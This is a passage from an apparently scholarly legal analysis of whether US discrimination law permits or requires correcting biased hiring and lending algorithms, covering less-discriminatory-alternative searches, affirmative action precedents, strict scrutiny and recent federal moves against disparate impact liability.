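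They also prove that deciding whether a model exists with a smaller disparity and no loss of usefulness is NP-complete, meaning that no known method solves every case quickly. But they show that a firm with full information about the population can efficiently get as close as it likes to the least discriminatory model. A firm therefore could not use the difficulty as an excuse for leaving a large disparity in place.

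In their practical test, they repeatedly drew random samples from the same kind of census data that Black and Fredrikson used, trained up to 100 models and kept the one with the smallest disparity on a separate set of records. On a third set, which they had not used to choose the model, the chosen model's disparity fell on average as they trained more models, and its usefulness did not fall. But with more models to choose from, they became less likely to have picked the one that was really best.

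A court would still need to know how confident to be. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) sets out a statistical test for limited data. The test starts from the hypothesis that no less discriminatory alternative exists. An alternative must be at least as accurate as the existing model for each group, so a model that reduced the disparity by making worse predictions about A would not qualify. That condition would answer part of the 24 applicants' complaint.

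### Searching in US lending

The best-documented search was in consumer lending. Upstart, which uses machine learning to approve and price loans, had drawn criticism for using data about borrowers' education. In December 2020 it agreed with two advocacy groups, the Student Borrower Protection Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, to have the law firm Relman Colfax examine its model as an independent monitor. Black and colleagues use Relman Colfax's public reports to describe what followed. Black's coauthors Koepke and Hsu had advised the Legal Defense Fund during the process.

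The monitor found that the model approved black applicants at a significantly lower rate than white applicants. It then trained alternatives on every subset of the model's variables and adjusted the training settings. To decide which alternatives were good enough, it estimated the uncertainty in Upstart's own measure of performance. The true value would lie within 10 points of the average with 68% confidence, and within 20 points with 95% confidence.

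One alternative significantly reduced the gaps in approval rates for black and Hispanic applicants while staying within the 10-point band. Another reduced them further but was only within the 20-point band. Upstart declined to adopt the monitor's approach, saying it would unacceptably reduce accuracy, and the parties announced an impasse in March 2024. The search had taken almost two years, and Upstart had already replaced the model under examination by then.

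The disagreement shows a problem with calling two models "equally accurate". The monitor reasoned that Upstart already accepted this much uncertainty, so any model within that range should serve the same purpose. But a model that scores eight points worse is probably somewhat less accurate, even if the data can't rule out that the two are equal. A lender with millions of loans may care about a difference that isn't statistically significant. A wider range of uncertainty lets a search find more alternatives, but it also makes it harder to say that choosing one sacrifices no accuracy.

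Accuracy also depends on the records. If tenant-screening software learns from eviction and criminal records that reflect discrimination, two models may reproduce that discrimination equally well. Black and colleagues think a firm in that position should stop using the software, and should not be able to defend it by showing that it searched for a less discriminatory model.

Regulation B generally bars lenders from asking applicants their race outside mortgage lending, so they usually have to estimate it, for instance from names and addresses, before they can measure a disparity. Withholding information from the model does not replace a search for alternatives. In *Big Data and Discrimination*, Gillis and Spiess (2019) simulated loan pricing with real mortgage applications and invented default rates, and found that restricting the model's variables could widen the gaps in price. They suggested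 that regulators test lenders' pricing rules before use. By 2024 several federal and state agencies were telling firms to search for alternatives, but in 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed to remove disparate impact from Regulation B.

Lending also differs from hiring in who loses from a correction. An employer with 240 places cannot hire another applicant from B without turning away someone else. A lender can often approve more borrowers from B and still lend to everyone from A it would have approved before. If the additional loans perform worse, the lender earns less or charges other borrowers more. But unless its funds are limited, there may be no rejected applicant who can say that someone else received his loan.

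## Affirmative action as a justification

Even if the 24 applicants from group A persuade a court that the correction was disparate treatment, the employer could still win. Thirty years before *Ricci*, the Supreme Court held that Title VII permits some voluntary affirmative action, measures that favour an under-represented group to bring in more of its members.

### Two plans the Supreme Court upheld

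In 1974, five of the 273 skilled craft workers at Kaiser Aluminum's plant in Gramercy, Louisiana, were black, while black people made up about 39% of the area's workforce. Kaiser had hired only people with craft experience, which few black workers could get because the craft unions had long excluded them. Kaiser and the steelworkers' union agreed to train production workers for craft jobs and to reserve half the training places for black employees until the black share of craft workers roughly matched the local workforce. In the first year, seven black and six white workers got places. The seven black workers all had less seniority than several white workers whom Kaiser turned down, including Brian Weber, who sued.

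In *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979), the Supreme Court ruled for Kaiser by five votes to two. Justice Brennan admitted that the words of Title VII gave Weber's claim some force, but he relied on the statute's purpose of opening closed occupations to black workers. He also noted that subsection (j) provides only that Title VII does not require preferential treatment, though Congress could have written that the statute does not permit it. Brennan declined to draw an exact line between lawful and unlawful plans. He approved this one because it aimed to break down an old pattern of segregation, required no white worker to be fired, left half the places open to white workers and would end once the imbalance was gone.

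*Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987) concerned affirmative action for women. Santa Clara County's transportation agency in California had 238 skilled craft workers, all of them men, although women made up 36.4% of the local labour market. The agency's plan reserved no places for women but let managers treat sex as one factor. When a road dispatcher's job opened, Paul Johnson scored 75 in an interview and Diane Joyce scored 73. A second panel recommended Johnson, but the agency's director chose Joyce. Six justices upheld the choice.

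Brennan, again writing for the Court, held that an employer with a plan needs to point to a "manifest imbalance" in a traditionally segregated job, not to evidence that it broke the law itself. For skilled jobs, the comparison is with people qualified to do them. The rejected candidate then has to prove that the plan is invalid. Justice O'Connor agreed with the result but would have required enough evidence for a prima facie case against the employer.

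### Bent's case for a fairness constraint

Bent considers affirmative action the most promising justification for a corrected algorithm. He imagines an employer that knows the research on biased models, sees signs of a racial disparity when it tests its own design on sample data, and adds a fairness constraint before it hires anyone. He doubts that this employer could satisfy *Ricci*, because an accurate model probably meets the business-necessity test, but the test in *Weber* and *Johnson* does not depend on the model.

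| | *Ricci* | *Weber* and *Johnson* |
|---|---|---|
| What the employer needs | Strong evidence that it would lose a disparate impact suit | A manifest imbalance in a traditionally segregated job |
| Who has the burden of proof | The employer | The rejected applicant, who must prove the plan invalid |
| Effect of a very accurate model | Weakens the defence | None directly |

If Bent is right, an employer can correct an algorithm without the evidence *Ricci* demands, which Barocas and Selbst's fourth premise says employers will seldom have. But he has to explain why *Ricci* would not govern that employer too. Kennedy did not apply *Weber* or *Johnson* to New Haven, and Bent argues that nobody should presume the Supreme Court overruled two precedents without saying so. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held the same in *Shea v. Kerry* (2015). Bent draws the boundary between the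 two doctrines from *Brennan*, the case about New York's school custodians, in which the Second Circuit described an affirmative action plan as something an employer sets up in advance to benefit a whole class. An employer that throws out results because of their racial composition is giving benefits to particular people and must meet *Ricci*. A constraint that an engineer adds during design fits the court's description of an affirmative action plan.

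The reconciliation is sensible, but courts might not accept it. As the table suggests, an employer would need less evidence to prefer one group for several years than New Haven needed to discard one exam. Ginsburg used that comparison in her *Ricci* dissent to argue that New Haven should have won. A judge could instead use it as a reason to limit *Weber*. The legal scholar Sachin Pandya, whom Bent cites, described *Ricci* as a "stealth erosion" of the older cases.

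Even under *Weber*, the employer with a thousand applicants could not justify affirmative action by its model's ratio of 0.5 alone, because the relevant imbalance is among people who already hold the jobs. If group B makes up 40% of qualified workers and holds 38% of the jobs, there is no manifest imbalance to correct, however badly the new model treats B. There probably is a manifest imbalance if B holds 5% of the jobs in a trade that long excluded it.

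The plan must also be temporary. A constraint that keeps the ratio of selection rates at 0.8 in every hiring round has no end, and it looks like a device for maintaining a balance instead of reaching one. An engineer could tie the penalty to the workforce:

λₜ = λ₀ · max(0, 1 − sₜ/s*)

Here sₜ is B's share of the jobs in year t, and s* is B's share of qualified workers. If s* is 40%, the penalty starts near full strength when B holds 5% of the jobs, halves when B reaches 20% and disappears at 40%.

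The effect on group A should cause less difficulty. Nobody loses a job they already have, and A still gets 156 of the 240 places, a larger share than Kaiser left to white workers. But the defence probably requires a real affirmative action plan. The Supreme Court has never defined what counts as one, but an employer would struggle to present a setting that its vendor switched on without telling it as its own remedy for past exclusion. The employer must also adopt the plan before scoring anyone. If it reruns the selection afterwards, as in the original example, *Ricci* applies again under *Brennan*. If the model's score counts as a test, *Dean* suggests that even a valid plan will not excuse separate cutoffs for each group.

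### Kim's objection

In *Race-Aware Algorithms*, Kim argues that scholars who justify race-aware design as affirmative action concede that it discriminates against white people, and so take on a heavy burden of justification. In her view, they also imply that the uncorrected algorithm was neutral. She would first ask whether a particular step discriminates, since she thinks much redesign does not.

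Bent had answered an earlier version of Kim's argument. He agrees that an employer may stop using a biased model, but he sees a significant difference between discarding a model and repairing it with a constraint calculated from race. In a footnote he offers an analogy that helps Kim. An employer could try a race-neutral selection method, check its results against the four-fifths rule and, if it fails, move on to the next best method. A group fairness constraint arguably does the same thing very quickly. Bent warns that the analogy also invites comparison with a quota.

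Kim's order of questions works better in court, because an employer can deny discrimination and plead affirmative action if that denial fails. But a written plan that announces a preference for group B supports the affirmative action argument while making the denial much harder to believe.

### Strict scrutiny

A public employer whose affirmative action plan is valid under Title VII must still satisfy the Constitution. Brennan acknowledged in *Johnson* that the Constitution may forbid more than the statute does. A racial classification survives strict scrutiny only if it is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest. Until 2023 the Supreme Court accepted two interests that might have supported a corrected algorithm: diversity in higher education and remedying the government's own past discrimination.

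The remedial and diversity justifications for affirmative action both come from *Regents of the University of California v. Bakke* (1978). The medical school at Davis reserved 16 of its 100 places for minority applicants. Justice Powell, whose opinion controlled the outcome, rejected the argument that the school was remedying discrimination in society generally, because he thought such discrimination was too vague a concept to justify burdening individuals. The school had opened only in 1968 and could not point to any discrimination of its own. Powell accepted diversity as a compelling interest, but only if the school considered each applicant as an individual.

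The Supreme Court applied that condition to two University of Michigan admissions systems in 2003. The university scored undergraduate applicants on a 150-point scale and gave members of under-represented minorities 20 points. In *Gratz v. Bollinger*, the Court struck this down as too mechanical. In *Grutter v. Bollinger*, decided the same day, it upheld the law school's system, in which staff read each file as a whole and gave race no fixed weight.

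Kennedy took the strong-basis test partly from *Richmond v. J. A. Croson Co.* (1989), which shows what the remedial interest requires. Richmond, Virginia, required its main contractors to subcontract at least 30% of each contract's value to minority-owned firms. The city's population was half black, and minority-owned firms had received 0.67% of its main construction contracts. The Court rejected the comparison between these figures because most residents are not qualified building contractors, and Richmond had not counted the minority firms able to do the work. The plan also covered groups such as Aleuts, without evidence that they had suffered discrimination in Richmond. But Justice O'Connor wrote that a city could act if it had been a "passive participant" in an industry's discrimination, for instance by paying firms that excluded minority subcontractors.

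### Ho and Xiang's choice of precedent

In *Affirmative Algorithms*, Ho and Xiang (2020) argued that the admissions cases are incompatible with fairness methods and that the contracting cases are a better legal basis for them. Any preference in a model has a calculable size. Separate loan cutoffs for two races work like Michigan's 20 points, and an engineer cannot recreate the law school's unweighted judgement in code. If the Constitution requires individual consideration by a person, a public body may be unable to use an algorithm for this purpose.

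Ho and Xiang argue that a model is not comparable to the admissions program in *Grutter* merely because race is one of its many variables, since race was also one of many in *Gratz*, alongside grades, test scores and several other factors. The number of variables does not determine how much each one matters. A program can also be unlawful even if it uses race only at the margin and in either direction. In *Parents Involved* (2007), the Supreme Court struck down Seattle's use of race to break ties for places at oversubscribed schools, which favoured whichever students would bring a school's racial balance closer to the district's.

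Contracting law does not treat numerical adjustments or targets as suspect in themselves. Some programmes set targets, such as 5% of contracts, and others adjusted prices. With a 10% adjustment, an agency could treat a rival's $100,000 bid as $110,000, so a minority-owned firm bidding $108,000 would win. Ho and Xiang note that when a federal appeals court struck down a Defense Department programme with a price adjustment, it objected to the quality of the department's studies, not to the use of different thresholds.

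On narrow tailoring, they also argue that ignoring race will rarely be the least restrictive means, because a model that ignores race is often both less accurate and less fair than one that uses it. This follows from the results on disparate learning processes, but it is probably wrong about what judges want. Judges test narrow tailoring mainly by the burden on individuals and the availability of race-neutral methods, and they may think the Constitution requires accepting a loss of accuracy.

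### Measuring an actor's own share

Under Ho and Xiang's approach, a public body may correct only as much of a disparity as its own discrimination caused. They suggest that if Michigan had shown that its preference for alumni's children put minority applicants at an average disadvantage of 20 points, that might have justified awarding those applicants 20 points. Engineers have many fairness definitions to choose from and little guidance on how large a correction should be. Measuring how much of the disparity the body's own discrimination caused would help them choose a definition and set the size of the correction.

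Suppose the employer with a thousand applicants is a city. Its supervisors rated employees from group B too low, and the model learned from those ratings. The city compares the ratings of employees with equal output, estimates how many points the supervisors took from members of B, restores those points and trains the model again. If the gap in selection rates falls from 15 percentage points to 10, the city caused five of the 15. With the total number of hires fixed, the number of places it may move is

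m = g / (1/n_A + 1/n_B)

where g is the part of the gap that the city caused, and n_A and n_B are the numbers of applicants. With 600 and 400 applicants and g at 0.05, m is 12. To move 24 places, the city would have to show that it caused 10 of the 15 points. The four-fifths guideline plays no part in the calculation.

Finding g is hard because the city needs output records that its supervisors did not influence, and because causes can compound each other. Suppose that removing the supervisors' bias narrows the gap by five points, removing the effect of unequal schooling narrows it by four, and removing both narrows it by 12. The extra three points come from the two causes acting together, and no statistical method can determine whether the city should be held responsible for them.

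Xiang took the idea further in a later article, *Reconciling Legal and Technical Approaches to Algorithmic Bias*. Most fairness methods work with correlations, while discrimination law concerns what happened "because of" race. She proposed that courts stop asking whether a protected attribute appears in an algorithm and allow methods that use the attribute to cancel causal effects of race in the data. In the city's case, an engineer would draw a diagram of how race affects ratings, schooling and output, estimate the effect along each path, and remove the effects of the unlawful paths.

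Causal methods match the law's vocabulary, but a causal diagram rests on assumptions that often cannot be checked against the data. Ho and Xiang had already noted that existing causal methods do not distinguish the sources of a disparity or establish who is responsible for them. Even if a causal method perfectly removed the effect of unequal schooling, it could still exceed what *Croson* allows, because the city as an employer did not run the schools.

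Ho and Xiang accept that their approach would leave much discrimination uncorrected. A new agency has no past discrimination of its own to remedy, and an agency that trains its model on a technology company's records may reproduce the company's bias without being responsible for it. The approach also gives cities a reason not to document their own discrimination, since better documentation gives stronger evidence to people who want to sue them.

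### Students for Fair Admissions

In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court held that the admissions systems of Harvard and the University of North Carolina, which both followed *Grutter*, were unlawful. Chief Justice Roberts found that the universities' goals were too vague for a court to measure, that their racial categories were arbitrary, and that their programmes had no logical end point. He reasoned that because places were limited, benefiting some applicants necessarily disadvantaged others.

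The decision effectively ruled out diversity as a justification, which Ho and Xiang had already judged useless for algorithms. An engineer can answer Roberts's first complaint because a ratio of selection rates is easy to measure, but a measurable goal does not help if the interest behind it is not compelling. His other complaints apply directly to disparity penalties, which need data on race, usually in broad categories such as "Asian", and often have no end date. The 24 applicants could also rely on his remark about limited places, almost word for word.

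Remedying past discrimination can still justify affirmative action in principle. Roberts wrote that the Court had accepted only a few interests, including remedying specific, identified past discrimination that violated the Constitution or a statute. That is close to what Ho and Xiang proposed, so their insistence on measuring an actor's own responsibility seems well judged. But the requirement of a legal violation is a serious obstacle, because a model that learned from an unrepresentative sample may have harmed one group without anyone breaking the law.

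It is unclear whether a past disparate impact violation would count, which matters a great deal for algorithms because they mostly discriminate without intent. The words "or a statute" seem to include such violations. But in a footnote to its June 2026 opinion, the Office of Legal Counsel quotes the Court's formula from *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), a voting-rights decision, and adds the word "[intentional]", which is not in the Court's sentence, before "discrimination". If judges accept the addition, a public employer could almost never rely on this justification to correct an algorithm's accidental bias.

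Contracting programmes have also suffered legal setbacks since 2023. Within weeks of the decision, a federal judge in Tennessee stopped the Small Business Administration from presuming that members of certain racial groups were disadvantaged, partly because the government had not identified specific discrimination to remedy. The Office of Legal Counsel (2025) restated its view that strict scrutiny applies whenever the federal government voluntarily adopts a racial classification, including in its own hiring. In June 2026 the Justice Department concluded that the Agriculture Department's preferences for "socially disadvantaged" groups were unlawful.

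A public employer may be on safer legal ground if it avoids racial classifications. A selective high school in Virginia replaced its entrance test with a system that reserved places for top students from each middle school. Opponents said the school board wanted fewer Asian American students, but a federal appeals court upheld the change in *Coalition for TJ* (2023), and the Supreme Court declined to review the decision. The Office of Legal Counsel takes the opposite view, that even a race-neutral step is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter racial balance. A retrained model that applies the same cutoff to everyone would be lawful under the court's approach but suspect under the Office's.

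### Corrections by sex

The constitutional test is easier to meet for sex than for race. Under intermediate scrutiny, the government must show that the classification is substantially related to an important objective. The test comes from *Craig v. Boren* (1976), which concerned an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but men only at 21. Ho and Xiang recount that the state showed 2% of young men had been arrested for drunk driving, compared with 0.18% of young women. The Court struck the law down even though the men's rate was about 11 times as high, so a real statistical difference does not by itself justify treating the sexes differently.

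In *Califano v. Webster* (1977), the Court upheld a pension formula that let women leave out more low-earning years than men could, because it compensated for long-standing discrimination against women at work. Congress did not have to trace the disadvantage to its own conduct, whereas Richmond would have had to do so for a race-based remedy. A city could therefore defend a correction for women more easily than the same correction for black applicants, which is odd given that the Equal Protection Clause followed the abolition of slavery. Title VII does not distinguish between race and sex in this way, and a private employer would rely on *Weber* and *Johnson* in both cases.

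### Whether *Weber* and *Johnson* still stand

The Supreme Court has not overruled its decisions allowing some affirmative action under Title VII, so lower courts must still follow them. *Students for Fair Admissions* interpreted the Equal Protection Clause and Title VI, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers recipients of federal money. It did not interpret Title VII. But Justice Gorsuch pointed out in a concurrence that Titles VI and VII use much the same language, and he read that language as a ban on treating any individual worse because of race, whatever the motive.

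Employers can no longer justify a correction by diversity alone. In *Massey v. Borough of Bergenfield* (2026), Judge Bove wrote for the Third Circuit that a preference for diversity is not a legitimate reason for an employment decision. The EEOC had taken the same position in March 2025. The narrower remedial defence may still be available. In *American Alliance for Equal Rights v. Fearless Fund* (2024), the Eleventh Circuit relied on an 1866 statute on racial equality in contracts to block a grant contest open only to businesses owned by black women. The court assumed that a remedial exception might exist but held that the contest could not qualify, because it completely excluded everyone else. A fairness constraint that leaves 156 of 240 places to group A does not completely exclude that group.

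The federal agencies have withdrawn their support. On June 29, 2026, the EEOC voted to rescind its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action, and its announcement relied on the Supreme Court's statement that Title VII gives every individual the same protections (EEOC, 2026). The guidelines suited algorithms unusually well because, as the Office of Legal Counsel describes them, they let an employer act on an analysis showing a likely adverse impact from "existing or contemplated practices", without first establishing a violation. An employer that tested a model on past records and corrected the model before using it could have fitted that description closely.

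Employers who followed the guidelines in good faith also had a statutory defence. According to Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026), it may remain available for actions taken before the rescission but not for later ones. The practical loss may be small. DirectEmployers (2026), an employers' association, reports that the commission could not find any court decision in which the guidelines had protected an employer. The commission left it to the Justice Department to say whether *Weber* and *Johnson* remain good law.

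The department has not answered it directly. The Office of Legal Counsel wrote that "some might argue" against the two decisions on three grounds: the Court paid too little attention to the statute's words, the decisions are inconsistent with the logic of *Ames*, and the recent cases on racial preferences have weakened them. The first is the strongest, because Brennan openly put the statute's purpose above its text and the present Court usually does the reverse. *Ames* decided only what majority-group plaintiffs must prove, but its reasoning about individuals is hard to reconcile with a rule that lets an employer prefer one group.

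On the other side, the Court is more reluctant to overrule its interpretation of a statute than of the Constitution, because Congress can correct its reading of a statute. Congress rewrote much of Title VII in 1991 without overturning either decision, and it provided that its amendments did not affect lawful affirmative action. The Office of Legal Counsel also maintains that, at a minimum, race-based decisions are permissible only to remedy specific past discrimination. But it takes that rule from *Callais*, a constitutional case about government, and Kaiser was a private company.

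Former EEOC officials quoted by FindLaw stress that the Court has not overturned either case, but say that the rescission exposes employers with such plans to "more legal risk". A private employer that adopted Bent's defence in late 2026 could rely on binding precedent in a trial court. It would also give the Supreme Court a chance to reconsider that precedent, in a case where the employer's own code records how much weight it gave to race.

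## Whether a law that requires correction is constitutional

An employer that chooses to correct its model needs a justification under Title VII, and the affirmative action defence may not last. A legislature could try to solve this problem by requiring the correction. Barocas and Selbst doubted that this would work, because such a law would lead employers to correct models for their racial results, which *Ricci* restricts.

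Barocas and Selbst's prediction is stronger for state laws than for the federal amendment they used as their example, because only Congress can amend Title VII. Section 708 of Title VII leaves state discrimination laws in force unless they purport "to require or permit" something that Title VII makes unlawful. If a correction is disparate treatment under *Ricci*, a state law requiring employers to make it would therefore fail without any constitutional ruling.

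A constitutional objection would also apply to Congress, and to laws on lending and housing as well as employment.

### Scalia's argument

Scalia set out the objection in his *Ricci* concurrence. He wrote that disparate impact law places "a racial thumb on the scales" because it often makes employers examine the racial results of their practices and make decisions because of those results. The majority had just held that such decisions are discriminatory. Scalia reasoned that if the government may not discriminate by race, it may not order others to do so.

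He cited *Buchanan v. Warley* (1917), in which the Supreme Court struck down a Louisville ordinance that barred black people from moving into houses on mostly white blocks, and white people from moving into houses on mostly black ones. The city was making private owners choose their buyers by race. By the same reasoning, the Constitution could invalidate a law about private hiring, even though it binds only government.

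The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a Louisville owner could not obey the ordinance without sorting buyers by race, while an employer can obey Title VII by keeping a valid test, whatever its results, or by dropping a useless one for everybody. Scalia's argument therefore also depends on the claim that dropping a practice because of its racial results is itself racial discrimination. This claim is Barocas and Selbst's second premise, on the broadest reading of *Ricci*.

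Scalia considered the defence that disparate impact may be only a way to "smoke out" employers who discriminate on purpose and hide it. He doubted this, because an employer that proves its good faith can still lose. The Eleventh Circuit had been more receptive ten years earlier, in a suit against Alabama. It held that Congress could make states answer disparate impact claims, because the three steps of such a claim are aimed at the same injury as the Equal Protection Clause. An employer that keeps a practice with a large disparity, no business reason and a better alternative probably has a motive it won't admit. But the court was deciding whether Alabama was immune from the suit, not whether the law forces anyone to discriminate.

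This defence would do little to help people disadvantaged by algorithms. A model trained on too few examples from group B can discriminate even if no one has a motive to hide. If courts upheld disparate impact law only as a way to find concealed intent, it might not cover the cases that worried Barocas and Selbst.

### The limits in *Inclusive Communities*

Kennedy returned to the subject six years after *Ricci*, in *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015). The department distributed federal tax credits to developers of low-income housing. A Dallas nonprofit that helped families find homes showed that, between 1999 and 2008, the department had approved credits for 49.7% of the proposed units in areas where fewer than 10% of residents were white, compared with 37.4% in areas where at least 90% were white. The nonprofit said this concentrated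 low-income housing in black neighbourhoods and kept the region segregated.

By five votes to four, the Supreme Court held that the Fair Housing Act permits disparate impact claims. This was a ruling about a statute, so the Court did not decide whether Scalia was right. But Kennedy wrote that "serious constitutional questions" could arise if defendants were liable for bare disparities, because they might then adopt quotas to protect themselves. He listed several limits that would prevent this:

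- The plaintiff must identify a policy and show that it causes the disparity, a requirement Kennedy called "robust causality".
- The defendant must have room to explain the valid interest its policy serves, and the law should remove only "artificial, arbitrary, and unnecessary barriers".
- A court's remedy should concentrate on ending the offending practice. If more is necessary, the court should try to use race-neutral means, since racial targets or quotas might raise harder constitutional questions.

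Kennedy added that housing authorities may pursue diversity with race-neutral tools, and that "mere awareness of race" does not doom the effort at the outset. This is hard to reconcile with a broad reading of Scalia's concurrence, under which looking at racial results and responding to them would always be suspect.

The limit on remedies is easy to apply to algorithms. A court would be removing a barrier if it told an employer to stop using commuting distance or to measure job performance better, but it would be setting a racial target if it ordered the employer to adjust a disparity penalty until the ratio of selection rates reached 0.8.

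The causation requirement is harder to apply. An employer with an accurate model will argue that unequal schools and housing created the disparity and that its model only recorded it. Applicants from group B can reply that the employer created the disparity in hiring by choosing to use the model's predictions. If courts accept the employer's argument, disparate impact law will seldom require anyone to correct an accurate model. The law would then avoid most of the constitutional difficulty, because correcting an accurate model looks most like a preference. But it would leave in place the disparities that Barocas and Selbst thought hardest to justify.

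In 2016 the trial judge applied Kennedy's limits in the same case and ruled for Texas because the nonprofit had not tied the disparity to a specific enough policy. It is less certain how long the rest of the Supreme Court's decision will last, since three of the five justices in the majority have left the Court.

### Neutral rules adopted for racial reasons

Kennedy preferred race-neutral means but left open what counts as neutral. Officials might adopt a rule that treats everyone alike because they want different racial results, and a law requiring employers to retrain their models and use a single cutoff would make employers do the same. Two disputes about selective public schools offer the closest guidance.

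The first concerned Thomas Jefferson High School for Science and Technology in Virginia. In 2020 the Fairfax County school board dropped the entrance exam and the application fee and reserved places for the top 1.5% of each middle school's eighth-grade class. Staff filled the remaining places by reviewing applications without seeing names or race. They gave credit for factors such as family poverty or attending a middle school that had sent few students before. The Asian American share of offers fell from 73% to 54%. A trial judge struck the policy down as racial balancing.

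In *Coalition for TJ v. Fairfax County School Board* (2023), the Fourth Circuit reversed by two votes to one. Judge King compared each group's share of offers with its share of applicants. Asian American students had submitted about 49% of the applications and received 54% of the offers, so he found that the policy did not disadvantage them. He also found that the board did not intend to harm them. It wanted more students from other groups, but it was free to pursue that aim by race-neutral means.

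The Supreme Court declined to review the case in February 2024, and Justice Alito, joined by Justice Thomas, dissented. He imagined a mostly white school where ten of the 12 basketball players are black and the principal tells the coach that this is too many. The coach drops five of them, using a rule that reserves places for players from each middle school as cover. Black players still make up 42% of the team, well above their 15% share of the students, so on King's reasoning nobody has suffered discrimination. Alito is persuasive about the measurement, because a group can do well overall while officials reject some of its members because of race.

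His example is less useful for the question of purpose. The principal wanted fewer black players, while the Fairfax board could say that it wanted to open the school to children from middle schools that had sent hardly anybody. Because the number of places is fixed, there is a question of whether those aims are different. The same question arises when an employer picks the model with the smaller disparity.

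The second dispute concerned Boston's three selective public schools. The city dropped their entrance exam for the 2021 admissions round, during the pandemic. It gave a fifth of the places to the students with the best grades and divided the rest among postal codes, starting with the poorest. The white share of places fell from about 40% to 31% and the Asian American share from 21% to 18%. Parents who sued had unusually strong evidence of motive. The school committee's chairman had mocked Asian names during a public meeting, and two members had exchanged messages disparaging white residents. The First Circuit still ruled for Boston in December 2023, mainly because white and Asian American students continued to receive a larger share of places than their share of the city's children.

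The Supreme Court declined this case too, in December 2024. Alito, again joined by Thomas, called the lower courts' approach "a glaring constitutional error". Justice Gorsuch agreed with the refusal because Boston had already replaced the policy, but wrote that he shared Alito's concerns. A refusal to hear a case sets no precedent, so the two appeals court decisions stand in their own regions. Three justices have signalled that they would reconsider them.

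If the employer in the example of the thousand applicants were a city, the choice of comparison would decide the case. Group A's share of the places fell from 75% under the original model to 65% under the corrected one, which was still above its 60% share of the applications.

| Comparison | Result for group A |
|---|---|
| Share of places against share of applicants (Coalition for TJ) | 65% against 60%, so no disadvantage |
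| Share of places before and after the correction (Alito) | 75% falls to 65%, a loss of 24 places |

King's comparison would defeat an equal protection claim, but not necessarily one under Title VII, which protects individuals.

### What *Callais* adds

The Supreme Court came closer to Scalia's argument in a case about voting. Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act restricts electoral rules that dilute the votes of racial minorities, and for decades plaintiffs could win without proving discriminatory intent. About a third of Louisiana's people are black, but the state drew a congressional map in which one of six districts was majority-black. After a federal judge found in 2022 that this probably violated Section 2, the legislature drew a second majority-black district. Other voters then sued, arguing that the state had sorted people by race. Much like New Haven, Louisiana faced a lawsuit whichever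 map it chose.

The Supreme Court struck down the second map in *Louisiana v. Callais* on April 29, 2026, by six votes to three. Justice Alito wrote for the Court that Congress designed Section 2 to enforce the Constitution, "not collide with it", and that lower courts had sometimes applied the Court's precedents in ways that forced states to discriminate by race. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Redistricting* (2026) explains that the Court revised the standards for Section 2 claims and found that, under the new standards, the Act had not required a second district. Louisiana therefore had no compelling interest in drawing one. According to NOTUS, Justice Kagan's dissent said the decision completed the majority's "demolition" of the Act.

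*Callais* does not decide whether disparate impact law is constitutional, and it does not support Scalia's most drastic conclusion. The Supreme Court (2026) acknowledged that for years it had merely assumed that obeying the Voting Rights Act could justify using race. FindLaw reports that the majority has now reaffirmed that it can. The state needs a strong basis in evidence for thinking that the Act requires a race-conscious district. Kennedy borrowed this standard for *Ricci*, so a public employer could still argue that a valid civil rights statute required its correction.

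The decision is a greater threat because of how the Court reached it. The Court left Section 2 in place but read it narrowly enough to require race-conscious action much less often, so the state could no longer use the statute to justify what it had done. A court could treat Title VII the same way. If it accepted the Justice Department's 2026 standard, under which only irrational or arbitrary selection procedures are unlawful, employers would rarely need to correct a procedure to obey the law, and so could rarely cite the law as their reason for correcting one.

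The comparison has limits. Louisiana's legislature moved voters between districts by race, while a retrained model with one cutoff does not sort anyone by race. Disparate impact law also allows a business necessity defence and does not guarantee any group a share of jobs. A law's constitutionality is likely to depend more on what it requires employers to do than on whether it mentions disparities.

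| What a law might require | What the employer with 1,000 applicants would do | Constitutional risk |
|---|---|---|
| Publish selection rates | Report 30% and 15% | Low, because nobody's result changes |
| Remove variables unrelated to the job | Drop them for everyone | Low under *Inclusive Communities* |
| Use an equally accurate model with a smaller disparity | Compare models before hiring | Uncertain, and greatest if courts adopt Alito's view of purpose |
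| Reach a ratio of 0.8 | Move 24 places | High, because this is a racial target |
| Set a lower cutoff for group B | Apply a separate rule to each race | Very high, because this is a racial classification |

These are inferences from cases about housing, schools and electoral districts. No court seems to have held Title VII's disparate impact provision unconstitutional, or to have ruled on a law that required correcting an algorithm.

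### Federal action since April 2025

The executive branch has acted on Scalia's argument without waiting for a court to accept it. On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, that made it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability as far as possible. In it, he asserted that such liability "all but requires individuals and businesses to consider race" and to balance by race to avoid lawsuits. He told agencies to give these cases low priority, told the attorney general to start repealing the relevant rules, and asked for a review of whether state disparate impact laws were pre-empted or unconstitutional.

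| Date | Body | Action | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | EEOC | Told staff to close charges that rested only on disparate impact | Private suits under Title VII |
| November 2025 | Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) | Proposed to remove disparate impact from Regulation B | The text of the credit statute |
| December 2025 | Justice Department | Repealed its disparate impact rules under Title VI | Title VI's ban on intentional discrimination |
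| January 2026 | Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) | Proposed to remove its disparate impact rule | *Inclusive Communities* |

The practical effect differs by statute. Under Title VII, a person can still sue after the EEOC closes their charge. In housing, the Supreme Court has held that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims, and HUD cannot overrule it. Repealing HUD's rule would leave the courts, rather than the agency, to set out what each side has to prove.

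The change could matter more in lending. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers disparate impact, and the regulation was the clearest statement that it does. Without the regulation, a borrower would have to persuade a court that the Act's text and history support that reading.

The constitutional question has already mattered for Title VI, which covers schools, hospitals, police forces and others that receive federal money. The Supreme Court held in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that Title VI itself bans only intentional discrimination and that private people cannot sue under the Justice Department's broader rules, so only federal officials could enforce them. The department repealed those rules on December 10, 2025, with immediate effect and without first asking for public comment.

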